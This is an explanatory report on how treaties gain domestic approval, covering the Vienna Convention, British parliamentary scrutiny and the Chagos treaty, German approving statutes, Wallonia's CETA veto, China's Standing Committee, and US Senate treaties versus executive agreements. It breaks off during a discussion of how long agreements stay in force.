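# Referendums and Parliamentary Ratification as Popular Authorization of International Commitments

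## How a treaty comes to bind a country, and what popular authorization requires

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Treaties settle borders, cut tariffs, ban weapons and create organizations with powers of their own. In many countries, the government needs approval at home before it can commit the country to an important treaty. Usually the parliament, or one chamber of it, gives that approval. A few countries put certain treaties to the voters in a referendum. Many international agreements need only the approval of the president or prime minister whose officials negotiated them.

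A treaty can outlast the government that made it and bind later governments. State consent is the agreement a government gives to a treaty in the name of its state, and it counts in international law whether or not the public approved. Popular authorization is approval by the people, or by representatives they can remove, that gives the commitment a democratic basis at home. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

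### The life of a treaty

Most of the rules on how states make treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The Convention is itself a treaty and went through the usual stages. A conference in Vienna adopted the text on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day, but it did not enter into force until 27 January 1980.

A treaty begins with negotiation, for which representatives normally carry "full powers", a document from their government naming them as its representatives. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need one, because other states may assume that they speak for their country. When the text is ready, the negotiating states adopt it, either unanimously or, at an international conference, normally by two thirds of those present and voting. Adoption settles only the wording, so a state can vote for a text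 and never join the treaty.

The next step is signature, which for most formal treaties means that the government intends to seek whatever approval its constitution requires. States may also agree that signature alone will bind them, and they often do so for less formal agreements.

Domestic approval is a vote by a country's parliament or electorate that permits the government to ratify a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, ratification is the international act by which a state formally tells the other parties that the treaty now binds it. A government usually ratifies by sending a signed document to the treaty's depositary, the government or organization that keeps the treaty's records. Newspapers tend to call the domestic vote "ratification", but a government that has approval can still decide not to ratify.

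Ratification originally had nothing to do with parliaments. The commentary to the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 1966 as the basis for the Convention, traces its history. A sovereign first used ratification to confirm that his envoy had been authorized to negotiate, and he had to ratify if the envoy's papers were in order. Later, states used the time between signature and ratification to let parliaments control the executive. As the volume of international business grew, governments began exchanging diplomatic notes that bound them at once. By 1966, states were concluding a very large proportion of their treaties without ratification.

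Both tendencies have continued. In *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*, law professors Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Mila Versteeg collected the treaty rules of 101 countries from 1815 to 2013 and found a sustained trend towards more parliamentary involvement. They also found that many countries let the executive conclude binding agreements without going through parliament, though typically under significant constraints.

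A treaty may not enter into force as soon as a country ratifies it. The terms in its text determine when it does, often once a specified number of states have ratified it. If the text includes no such terms, every negotiating state has to consent first.

The last stage takes place at home, and countries differ sharply over it. In some, which lawyers call monist, a ratified treaty is domestic law without further action by the legislature, and a judge can apply it like a statute. An Argentine court did so in 1998, in a case that Verdier and Versteeg (2015), in *International Law in National Legal Systems*, cite: it held that the government had violated an international covenant on social rights by failing to manufacture a vaccine against Argentine hemorrhagic fever. In dualist countries, of which Britain is the textbook example, a ratified treaty changes nothing in the domestic courts until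 parliament passes implementing legislation, a law that makes the treaty's obligations enforceable inside the country. (The line is less clean than the labels suggest, since courts in many monist countries decline to apply treaty provisions that they think need a statute to work.)

Dualism seems to give the public's representatives a second say on a treaty. Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021), in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*, cite the legal scholar John Jackson for the view that the need for a statute is a democratic check on treaty-making. The check works if the government waits to ratify until the statute has passed. If the government ratifies first and parliament then refuses the statute, the country is still bound by the treaty and will be in breach of it.

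### How a state can consent when its people have not

That result follows from Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, under which a state may not use its domestic law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. Domestic law here includes a conflicting statute, a constitutional court's ruling, and a referendum result that has the force of law. The other states made their agreement with the state as a whole, so they regard a later decision by one of its organs as an internal matter.

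A minister's signature can put a country under an obligation before anyone at home has voted. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. If two countries sign a treaty under which one will hand over a working power station, for example, the owner may not strip out the turbines while its parliament is still debating. The burden is fairly light, because a government can end it by making clear that it does not intend to ratify. The International Law Commission had wanted the duty to begin earlier, when a state agreed to negotiate, but the final Convention left that out.

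Article 46 applies when a government joins a treaty without the approval its own constitution requires. The state may not rely on that omission to escape the treaty unless the violation was "manifest" and concerned a domestic rule "of fundamental importance". A violation is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith.

In 1951 the Commission adopted the opposite principle, that a treaty binds a state only when an organ competent under its own constitution has given consent. By 1966 the majority had decided that this was too dangerous, because constitutions are hard for outsiders to read. One may require parliamentary approval for treaties of "special importance" and leave the executive to judge which those are. A government that questioned how another was handling a treaty at home would also be interfering in its affairs. Past disputes also supported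 the majority. No treaty partner had ever accepted a state's argument that its own constitution made a treaty invalid, and most states that argued this wanted to get out of the treaty for other reasons. Governments that promptly raised a genuine constitutional problem could normally fix it at home, and their partners gave them time.

The Commission reasoned, correctly, that any failure to follow the constitution is clearly the responsibility of the government concerned. This is hard to fault as an argument about fairness between governments, but it is weaker as an argument about fairness to the public, who bear the consequences when a government bypasses its own parliament even though they did not commit the fault.

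In an invented example, the constitution of Arvania requires parliament to approve treaties "of special importance". Its foreign minister signs an agreement that gives a neighbour a fixed share of a river for thirty years. The agreement takes effect on signature and has no exit clause. The ministry's lawyers consider it technical and never send it to parliament. Farmers downstream find out when the water drops, the government loses the next election over it, and the new parliament rejects the agreement with no votes in favour. Arvania must still provide the water, because its foreign minister had the standing to bind it, the neighbour could not be expected to know what counts as "special importance" in Arvanian law, and the parliamentary vote does not excuse non-performance. The state has validly consented, even though neither the people of Arvania nor their representatives in parliament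 ever agreed.

The leading real dispute came out the same way. In June 1975 the heads of state of Cameroon and Nigeria signed a declaration at Maroua that extended the maritime boundary between their countries. Nigeria later argued that the declaration was void because its constitution at the time required the Supreme Military Council to approve such acts, the Council had never done so, and Cameroon knew or should have known this. The International Court of Justice (2002) disagreed, holding that the declaration took effect when it was signed. The court accepted that rules on who may sign treaties for a state are of fundamental importance. But it said that a limit on a head of state's power is not manifest "unless at least properly publicized", and that states have no general duty to keep up with one another's constitutional law.

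The case differs from Arvania's. Nigeria had joined in correcting an error in the declaration in July 1975 and did not claim to have contested its validity before 1977, which would have hurt its case under almost any rule. The missing approval was also from a military council that voters could not remove, so neither side's account of the law involved popular authorization. The Court left open how a clearer rule would fare. A state whose published constitution flatly forbids a certain kind of treaty without a referendum would have a much better claim than Nigeria had, since the Commission members who wanted the exception had in mind heads of state who defied an unequivocal provision. How well the law of treaties protects a public from its own government therefore depends a good deal on how clearly the constitution is written.

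### Five questions about an approval

International law does not settle whether a people has authorized a commitment, so this report uses five questions, put together for this purpose, to compare the procedures that follow. Who decides, and can voters remove them? Could those who decide have refused, and would their refusal have stood? Did they know what they were approving? Does the approval cover what is later done under the treaty? Can the approval be withdrawn? No court applies this standard, and philosophers dispute whether consent is the right thing to look for.

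A legislature can approve a treaty without the public having any real say. In their survey of 101 countries, about 30 percent of them not fully democratic, Verdier and Versteeg found a correlation of only 0.06 between democracy and a rule requiring the legislature to approve treaties in advance. Autocracies adopt such rules too. An approval vote is therefore evidence of popular authorization only if we know that voters can remove the legislators who cast it. In a referendum the voters decide for themselves, though it still matters who chose the question and who will act on the answer.

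The power to refuse matters because a Yes vote is informative only if a No was possible. A government might hold the vote after ratification, when rejection would only put the country in breach. It might also lose a vote and then reach the same result by a route that needs none, or ask again until it wins. Repeating a vote is not always an abuse, since the treaty or the circumstances may have changed, but the more freely a government can do it, the less effect any single No has. Britain is hard to classify. Its Constitutional Reform and Governance Act of 2010 does not require Parliament to vote for a treaty, but if the House of Commons votes against one, the government may not ratify it, although it may submit it again. Cope and colleagues count this as a binding approval requirement but concede that it is borderline.

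Popular authorization can reasonably require that the treaty's main obligations were public before the vote, that somebody had an incentive to point out the bad parts, and that people were voting on the treaty and not mainly on something else. Requiring everyone to understand the text would disqualify every procedure, because few voters read treaties and not all members of parliament do.

Many treaties set up councils, courts and technical committees that make decisions for decades after the treaty enters into force, which raises the question of what the original approval covers. Someone who agrees to an organization's founding rules has agreed to some of what it will do, but surely not to everything it might do. How much the approval covers depends on how precisely the treaty defined the organization's powers and on whether new obligations require a fresh vote.

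Many of the people living under a treaty forty years after its approval will not have voted on it. If later majorities can withdraw, staying is some evidence that they still agree to it. Otherwise, the treaty's popular authorization rests entirely on the original vote. Withdrawal rules vary from treaty to treaty, and a lawful withdrawal can still be ruinously expensive.

A procedure can do well on refusal and badly on knowledge, and there is no common measure for combining these questions into a single score. Refusal comes closest to being indispensable, because it hardly matters how well informed the voters were if the answer could only have been Yes.

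Procedures for approving a treaty vary greatly in difficulty. The American president acting alone is at the easy end. Section 20 of the Danish constitution is near the other end. It requires the approval of five sixths of all members of parliament, and lets the government turn to the voters if it falls short of that majority. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that studies democratic institutions, reproduces the section in its collection *Legal provisions for mandatory referendums at national level*.

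| Procedure | Who votes | Majority needed | What triggers the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary approval, common form | Parliament | Usually an ordinary majority | The treaty is of a kind that the constitution reserves for parliament |
| Britain | House of Commons, if it chooses to | No Yes vote needed; a majority against blocks ratification | The government puts the treaty before Parliament |
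| US treaty | Senate | Two thirds of the senators present | The president submits the treaty |
| US congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress | Ordinary majority in each | The agreement rests on an act of Congress, passed before or after it is made |
| US sole executive agreement | Nobody | None | None; the president relies on his own constitutional authority |
| Denmark | Parliament, then voters if needed | Five sixths of all members, or an ordinary majority plus a referendum | A bill transfers constitutional powers to an international body |
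| Ireland | Voters, after both houses of parliament | Majority of votes cast | The treaty requires a change to the constitution |
| Switzerland, mandatory referendum | Voters and cantons | Majority of voters and majority of cantons | The country would join a collective security organization or a supranational community |
| Switzerland, optional referendum | Voters | Majority of voters | For certain treaties, 50,000 voters or eight cantons demand it within 100 days |

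## Approval by a parliament

Most countries give their parliaments a say on treaties, but what counts as approval varies. Some countries require a majority to vote for a treaty, while others let it go ahead unless a majority votes against it, so there may be no vote at all. The Netherlands falls between the two. A Dutch treaty can be approved without a vote after thirty days, but a fifth of the members of either chamber can insist on one.

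Requiring a positive vote is much more common. Research from 2019 found that 148 of 185 constitutions (80%) required parliamentary consent for some or all treaties. Arabella Lang, of the Law Society of England and Wales, cited this research in evidence to the House of Lords International Agreements Committee for its *Review of treaty scrutiny* (2025). The figures fit the long rise in parliamentary involvement that *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal* found. The count covers only constitutional texts, so it misses rules that exist only in ordinary statutes or political practice.

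Constitutions differ in which treaties they require parliament to approve. Many list the kinds that need approval and leave the rest to the executive. Article 53 of the French constitution, for example, requires parliamentary approval for peace and trade treaties, treaties on international organizations, and treaties that cost public money, alter statutes, affect personal status or change the national territory.

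### Britain: approval by silence

British governments began laying treaties before Parliament in 1924 under a convention called the Ponsonby Rule, which the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* turned into law. A minister must publish the treaty and lay a copy before both Houses, with a memorandum explaining it. If neither House passes a resolution against the treaty in the next 21 days on which both Houses sit, the government may then ratify it.

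If the Lords object, a minister can override them with a written statement explaining why the government should ratify the treaty anyway. If the Commons object, the minister must make the same kind of statement and then wait another 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can object again. Because there is no limit on the number of rounds, the Commons could in principle block a treaty indefinitely, but only by voting against ratification in every round.

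Ministers can extend the waiting period. They can also skip the procedure in exceptional cases, but only if neither House has already voted No. Lang described Parliament's power as a "pause button" that the government can take away.

The Commons have never used their power to object to a treaty under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. An objection needs a debate, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable. In PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, Emily Thornberry and Lord Goldsmith, who chaired the Commons and Lords committees that deal with treaties, complain that ministers refused time for debates on trade agreements, including those with Australia and New Zealand. The Lords have voted against one treaty under the Act, the asylum agreement with Rwanda, in January 2024.

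### The Chagos treaty

On 22 May 2025 Britain signed a treaty recognizing Mauritius as sovereign over the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean. Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia, the largest island and the site of a British-American military base, for at least 99 years. Curtis and McKinney (2025) put the average cost at £101 million a year in *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill 2024-25*, a briefing for members of Parliament.

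UK Parliament's *Agreement, done at London and Port Louis on 22 May 2025* (2025) records that the government laid the treaty on the day of signature. On 4 June, members of the Commons tabled two motions against ratification, but neither came to a vote. The Lords debated the treaty on 30 June and rejected a Conservative motion against it by 205 votes to 185, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025). If the motion had passed, the government could have overridden it with a ministerial statement. The waiting period ended on 3 July, six weeks after signature, without a vote on the treaty in the Commons, the elected chamber.

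Later events partly support the government's argument. Britain could not carry out the treaty without changing its own law, and ministers said they would pass the necessary statute before ratifying. Valerie Vaz MP's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2025) records that the Commons backed the implementing bill by 330 votes to 179 in September 2025. Members who opposed the treaty therefore had a chance to stop it, although they were voting on a bill about British law and could not change the treaty's terms.

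The United States held up the treaty, and its president has so far had more effect on it than the House of Commons. In April 2026 the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty told the Commons that President Trump's position appeared to have changed. Britain needed to update its 1966 agreement with the United States on the base before ratifying, but the two countries could not do so, and the bill would run out of time (Parallel Parliament, *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill*, 2026). In November 2026 the treaty was still unratified, and the British and Mauritian prime ministers had agreed only to work on a shared plan by the end of the year (The Rio Times, *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan*, 2026).

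### The complaints, and the government's answer

The Lords International Agreements Committee had just over three weeks to report on the Chagos treaty, and the government refused its request for more time. In a March 2026 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), Goldsmith, then the committee's outgoing chair, complained that governments since Brexit have given Parliament three or four months to examine free trade agreements but not other treaties of similar weight. Ministers can also often avoid the parliamentary scrutiny procedure by choosing a non-binding arrangement instead of a treaty, as the Home Office frequently does for agreements with other countries on returning migrants.

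Governments reply that the time allowed is enough for most treaties, that negotiators need flexibility, and that Parliament can consider a treaty when it passes implementing legislation. Goldsmith accepts that most treaties are routine and need no detailed scrutiny. The argument about legislation is weaker. Goldsmith (2025), in *Treaty scrutiny*, objects that the policy is already fixed by the time a bill arrives, and that many treaties need no bill. Mario Mendez, a law professor who gave evidence alongside Lang, cited the European Convention on Human Rights as a treaty of this second kind. Parliament neither debated it nor passed a statute for it, because the government thought British law already complied. Over the following decades, Britain repeatedly had to change its law after losing cases in the European Court of Human Rights.

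The Commons had a say on Chagos because giving up a territory requires a statute. Whether a treaty needs a statute has little to do with how important it is, so implementing legislation is an unreliable substitute for a vote on the treaty itself. Dualism doesn't explain why Britain lacks such a vote. Mendez pointed out that all five Nordic countries are dualist and require parliamentary approval, as do South Africa, Ghana and Malta.

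In January 2024 a Commons committee called for express parliamentary approval of every treaty (6 Pump Court, *Jill Barrett’s witness evidence cited*, 2024). Ministers have since accepted some practical improvements but declined to change the Act.

### Germany: an approving statute

Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, covers treaties that regulate the country's political relations or concern matters of federal legislation. The federal president may ratify such a treaty only after parliament has passed a statute approving it, so ratification cannot proceed if parliament does not act. The bill goes through the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *International Treaties* explains that the usual legislative procedure applies and that some treaties, depending on their content,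 need the Bundesrat's consent. The Bundesrat can object to other treaties, but the Bundestag can overrule it.

The statute also gives the treaty the force of federal law once Germany has ratified it. This largely removes the danger of ratifying before domestic law is ready, a danger that Britain does face. Lord Hannay, Britain's ambassador to the United Nations from 1990 to 1995, told the Lords inquiry that he had notified the UN of many ratifications without knowing that Britain lacked the powers to implement them.

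German governments can still act outside the procedure. In the 1980s the government agreed to the deployment of American Pershing II nuclear missiles without an approving statute, and the Green parliamentary group challenged this in court. In its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984), the German Federal Constitutional Court rejected the idea that every important act of foreign policy must take the form of a treaty needing the legislature's consent. It reasoned that such a requirement would encroach on the executive's own powers. The British complaint about form therefore applies in Germany too, and to a decision at least as grave as anything in the Chagos treaty. But Germany has a much stronger rule than Britain for agreements that its governments conclude as treaties.

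### What members can do with a finished text

The case for leaving treaties to a parliament is that its members have staff, committees and the power to call witnesses, which they can use to examine the treaties. They can also offer their support in return for changes or promises. They have to face the voters later, which gives them some reason to be careful.

Parliaments seem to use these advantages more when they can refuse a treaty. Witnesses told Goldsmith's committee that Parliament pays too little attention to treaties because its powers over them are weak. He contrasts this with the European Parliament, whose consent the EU needs for certain treaties, so negotiators have a reason to keep its members informed and find out early what they will accept. A required vote can also help negotiators. In a debate on a trade agreement with India, several members of the Lords argued that it is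 useful to be able to tell the other side that a demand "will not wash in Westminster".

The main objection to parliamentary approval is that members become involved too late. By the time a treaty reaches them, the governments have settled the text, and changing a clause would mean reopening the negotiations. The Bundestag's research service notes that the German parliament cannot formally object to a treaty during negotiations. When the approving bill arrives, members may not amend the treaty attached to it, so they must accept or reject it as a whole.

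Party discipline narrows the choice further. In a parliamentary system the government normally commands a majority, and members of the governing party who vote against a treaty publicly oppose their own ministers on something another country has already signed. A parliament may therefore hold a veto for decades and rarely use it. American senators are less bound by party discipline, as the next section explains.

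Parliaments may rarely reject agreements because members approve whatever ministers give them, or because ministers find out what members will accept and sign nothing else. In the second case, the veto is working well even though the voting record does not show it. Norway has tried to make this early influence more regular. Lang described a parliamentary committee with which the Norwegian government confidentially discusses important foreign and defence decisions before making them. Members therefore have a say while the text can still change, but the public cannot see how they used it.

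### Wallonia and the Canada trade agreement

In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a French-speaking Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, refused to approve an international agreement and benefited from refusing. All 28 EU governments supported the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between the EU and Canada. But Belgium could not give its assent without the backing of five regional and community administrations, including Wallonia's, according to *Wallonia premier says region not opposed to EU-Canada free trade deal* (2016), a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News. The Walloon parliament voted 46 to 16 against signing on 14 October, according to Agence Europe's *Walloon parliament refuses to allow Belgian government to sign CETA*.

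Paul Magnette, the head of the Walloon government, said that he wanted a deal. He objected above all to a special court in which foreign investors could bring claims against governments, and feared that big companies would use it to dictate public policy. The EU and Canada had to cancel the signing ceremony planned for 27 October, the day Belgium's political leaders reached an agreement among themselves. On 28 October the Walloon parliament approved CETA by 58 votes to 5, as Reuters' *Belgium’s Walloon parliament backs EU-Canada trade deal* (2016) reported, and the EU and Canada signed two days later.

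According to IISD's *CETA signed* (2016), Wallonia reportedly received assurances that the agreement would not harm local farmers. It also reportedly secured commitments that participation in the investment court would depend on each member state's specific approval, and that Belgium would ask the EU's Court of Justice whether that court was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice said in 2019 that it was. In the *Belgian CETA Declaration* (2016), the regional governments added that regulatory cooperation with Canada in their areas of power would need their parliaments' prior consent.

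These gains came as declarations and undertakings alongside the treaty, whose main text did not change. Even so, the parliament did much more than vote yes or no. This is probably the best evidence in this section that a parliament can bargain over a finished treaty if its refusal would count and its majority does not answer to the ministers who negotiated it.

When many bodies each hold a veto over a treaty, the risk of rejection grows with every body added. If forty parliaments must all approve a treaty, and each is 98 percent likely to do so independently of the others, the chance that all forty approve is about 45 percent. This calculation is only illustrative, because real parliaments watch one another. The last to agree can also ask for the most, since the others have already committed themselves.

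Walloons had about as much real say over CETA as any public in Europe. Canadians and some 500 million other Europeans had to wait for a regional parliament they could not vote out. One concession Wallonia won did help them, because it gave every member state a separate decision on the investment court. But Wallonia could just as easily have asked for something that benefited only Walloons.

### China's Standing Committee

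China also requires a parliamentary vote. Under its *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990), the State Council, the central government, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or abrogate the important ones. The full Congress has nearly 3,000 members and normally meets once a year. As *Chinese Foreign Relations Law* points out, the constitution gives the power to ratify treaties only to the Standing Committee, not to the full Congress.

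Under the 1990 law, only the committee can approve political treaties such as those on peace and friendship, border treaties, treaties on extradition and judicial assistance, treaties that conflict with existing Chinese law, and treaties whose parties have agreed that they need ratification. Regulations issued in 2022 specify ten types of such treaties. The State Council reviews each treaty and submits it to the committee, which approves it by a majority of all its members, not just those present. The committee can attach conditions. When it approved the international convention on tobacco control in August 2005, it added a ban on cigarette vending machines, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People’s Congress* (2005).

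On paper this is stricter than the British procedure, because a Chinese treaty on the list cannot be ratified just because legislators raise no objection. In practice the important decision comes earlier. The 2022 regulations, as China's State Council summarizes them, require officials to report treaties involving vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them. The Standing Committee would therefore be overruling the Party leadership if it refused such a treaty.

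The members of the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress, which decides whether to ratify treaties, have no electoral base independent of the Party. Voters directly elect only the township and county people's congresses, and the Party controls the nominations. From the county level up, each congress elects the one above it, and the National People's Congress elects the Standing Committee. Voters who object to a treaty therefore cannot vote out the members who approved it.

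## The United States: Senate treaties and executive agreements

American voters can remove every member of Congress who votes on a treaty, but they have much less control over whether Congress votes, because the president largely decides that. He can send an agreement to the Senate as a treaty, ask both houses to approve it by law, rely on a law that Congress passed years ago, or make the agreement alone. He needs no approval for an undertaking that is not legally binding.

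In international law, an agreement the president makes alone binds the United States as firmly as one the Senate has approved. The choice of procedure matters mostly domestically, and the rules for making it are loose. The State Department follows the Circular 175 guidelines, which list eight factors, including the risk to the country, past practice and the preference of Congress. In *Treaties' End*, Hathaway (2008) found that only two of the eight have much bearing on whether an agreement should go to the Senate or to both houses. The guidelines exist mainly to stop presidents from bypassing Congress altogether.

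### Treaties: two thirds of the senators present

Article II of the US Constitution lets the president make treaties with the "advice and consent" of the Senate if two thirds of the senators present agree. The House of Representatives has no vote.

*Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, describes the steps for considering a treaty. The president submits the text to the Senate, where it goes to the Foreign Relations Committee. The committee can send it to the full Senate, with or without a recommendation, or take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a two-year Congress ends, so it can remain in committee for decades.

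If the committee reports the treaty, senators may amend its text, though the other countries would then have to accept the changes. More often, the Senate attaches conditions to its resolution of ratification, the document that gives its consent. A reservation limits the obligations that the United States accepts, and an understanding records how the United States interprets a clause. A simple majority can add a condition, but the final vote needs two thirds. Senators can therefore do more with a finished treaty than members of the Bundestag, who can only approve or reject it.

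If the president then ratifies the treaty, it becomes federal law. Courts can apply some treaties directly, while others need implementing legislation, which the House must also pass. The Senate consented to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste in 1992. Hathaway noted that sixteen years later the United States had still not ratified it because Congress had not passed the implementing legislation.

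The Senate approved New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. With 97 senators voting, the required two-thirds majority was 65.

The best-known modern rejection came in October 1999, when the Senate voted on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear test explosions. Forty-eight senators voted for it, 51 voted against, and one voted "present". The treaty did not win even an ordinary majority, so it is a poor example of the harm done by the two-thirds rule. By Hathaway's count, the Senate had rejected 21 treaties in its history, and the 12 that had majority support are better examples.

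Most treaties that fail never reach a vote. The president cannot force one, and in January 2008, 48 treaties were waiting in the Senate. The oldest was a labour convention submitted in 1949. Others included the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which President Nixon submitted in 1971, and the test ban treaty, which remained pending after the Senate voted it down. Nobody can count the treaties that presidents never negotiated because they expected the Senate to reject them. Estes Kefauver, a member of the House who wanted to abolish the two-thirds rule in 1945, thought the loss of these treaties was part of the harm the rule did.

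### The blocking third

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. Since each state has two senators, the senators from 17 states are enough.

According to U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026), 341.8 million people lived in the United States in July 2025. The bureau's state figures, which the trade association AGC reproduces, give the 17 least populous states as Wyoming, Vermont, Alaska, North Dakota, South Dakota, Delaware, Rhode Island, Montana, Maine, New Hampshire, Hawaii, West Virginia, Nebraska, Idaho, New Mexico, Mississippi and Kansas. Together they have 25,158,105 people:

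25,158,105 ÷ 341,784,857 = 7.4 percent

In 1788 a minority of senators large enough to block a treaty had to come from states with at least a seventh of the population, and that minimum has since roughly halved.

This is a lower limit, because senators from Vermont and Hawaii seldom vote with those from Wyoming and Idaho. A blocking minority is more likely to be the core of one party, including senators from some large states. If the 34 senators came from the 17 most populous states instead, they would represent about 70 percent of the population.

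Sixty-seven senators from the 34 least populous states, which hold less than a third of the population, could approve a treaty. The two-thirds rule therefore ensures broad agreement among states without ensuring that the approving senators represent most Americans.

Absences also lower the number of votes needed, because the rule counts only senators who are present. In a bare quorum of 51 senators, 34 could approve a treaty and 18 could block it.

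### Congressional-executive agreements: a law passed by both houses

Congress approves a congressional-executive agreement by passing an ordinary act. Majorities in both houses pass the act, the president signs it, and the agreement gains the force of federal law. In practice, the act often needs 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority can hold up most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. For trade agreements, Congress has often adopted "fast track" rules, which guarantee a vote without amendments or a filibuster if the president has followed the negotiating objectives that Congress set.

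The leading example is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico. In November 1993 the House approved it by 234 votes to 200 and the Senate by 61 to 38. A treaty would have needed two-thirds of the 99 senators who voted, or 66, so the same Senate vote would have left NAFTA five votes short. The choice of procedure therefore probably decided whether the United States joined.

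Members of Congress voted on NAFTA after the governments had finished negotiating, so they could read what they were approving. For most congressional-executive agreements, Congress instead passes the authorizing law before the agreement exists. *International Agreements (Part II)* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) describes how much these laws vary. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 lets the president provide military aid on whatever terms he thinks will strengthen American security and promote world peace. The CLOUD Act, which covers sharing electronic data with foreign governments, allows agreements only with countries that meet detailed tests on privacy and civil liberties.

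Advance approval is much weaker evidence of popular authorization. Hathaway traced more than 800 agreements from the 1980s and 1990s to the Foreign Assistance Act. The members of Congress who passed the act decades earlier authorized a category of agreements, and could not have known the terms or even which governments the president would deal with. Later members could have repealed the act, but leaving it in place isn't much of a decision about any particular agreement.

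Congress has tried to get round this in some laws by making the president submit each agreement and wait. Under a law of 1976, fisheries agreements take effect 60 days after Congress receives them unless it objects. This gives the legislature less power than the similar British procedure of approval by silence, under which a majority of the House of Commons can block a treaty by itself. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn such executive decisions only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Stopping an agreement the president supports may therefore require two thirds of both houses.

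### Sole executive agreements: the president alone

A sole executive agreement needs no vote. It binds the United States internationally, but if it conflicts with a federal statute, American courts apply the statute. Most scholars think the president may make such agreements on far fewer subjects than treaties, though they disagree about which ones.

The Supreme Court has upheld agreements that settled Americans' financial claims against foreign governments, partly because the president has the power to recognize those governments. It has said much less about agreements on other subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) examines the legal authority that the State Department has given for recent agreements. For several, including the April 2025 agreement with Ukraine that set up a joint reconstruction investment fund, the department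 relied only on the president's own powers. It cited his authority over the "conduct of foreign relations", a phrase that does not appear in the Constitution. It cited the same authority for the agreement establishing the Board of Peace, an international body first proposed to oversee the rebuilding of Gaza.

Ukraine's parliament voted to approve the investment fund agreement, while in the United States the president approved it without a vote in Congress.

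An executive agreement can also rest on an earlier treaty. In the 1950s the Supreme Court upheld an agreement on criminal jurisdiction over American troops in Japan, partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements. The senators had also known that this one was coming. Whether senators knew of an agreement when they approved the treaty is a reasonable test of how far their approval extends, though it would be hard to show this for many later agreements.

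### Political commitments: no approval needed

A political commitment has no legal force, so the president can make it without any vote and either side can usually drop it at once. The best-known example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama made the deal without Senate approval, and President Trump abandoned it in 2018.

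Political commitments can still have serious effects. In March 2025 the United States and El Salvador exchanged diplomatic notes under which El Salvador would receive money and other support for taking people the United States was removing. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, uses the notes as an example of a commitment that is not legally binding. El Salvador still detained the people sent there. The State Department sent Congress the text only after the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee formally requested it under a reporting law.

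In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad, which the State Department also reported as nonbinding. A political understanding on the military use of AI is nonbinding too. The rules on approving treaties did not apply, as with the Pershing missiles in Germany.

### How often presidents use each route

The United States now makes only a minority of its binding international agreements as treaties. For the years 1980 to 2000, Hathaway counted 375 treaties and 2,744 other binding agreements, after excluding those most obviously made on the president's authority alone. Treaties made up 12 percent of the total.

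The count of 2,744 probably includes some agreements that Congress never authorized. Executive agreements rarely state their legal authority, so Hathaway and a research assistant searched the statute books for laws that could have authorized them. They found such laws for the main subjects, but did not run this search for a miscellaneous group of 782 agreements. In the whole period, Congress approved only a small number of agreements after they were negotiated, as it did with NAFTA.

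Subject matter partly explains which form was used. Extradition accounted for 103 of the treaties and taxation for 73, while the most common subjects of executive agreements were defence, trade, debt and postal services. All five human rights agreements were treaties. But investment produced 43 treaties and 77 congressional-executive agreements, and Hathaway found no principle that separated them. Treaties were more likely to be multilateral, but executive agreements still slightly outnumbered them among multilateral agreements, 152 to 130.

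Later figures show the same pattern. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, counted 524 executive agreements in President Obama's first term alone. An earlier draft of the article says the Senate approved only 19 treaties during his presidency. The newest figures cover October 2023 to March 2025, when the State Department reported to Congress 311 agreements and significant political commitments. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, notes that 88 of these, more than a quarter, were not legally binding.

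### Do treaties last longer?

A two-thirds Senate vote is hard to win, but it could be worth the effort if it makes American promises more reliable. Nyarko tested whether it does by measuring how long agreements stayed in force.

His data cover 7,966 agreements made between 1982 and 2012 that appeared in the State Department's official list of treaties in force. About 5 percent were treaties in the American sense, a lower share than in Hathaway's count because he did not try to remove the president's sole agreements. He treated an agreement as having ended if it dropped off the list from one year to the next, and 20 percent had dropped off by the end of the period.

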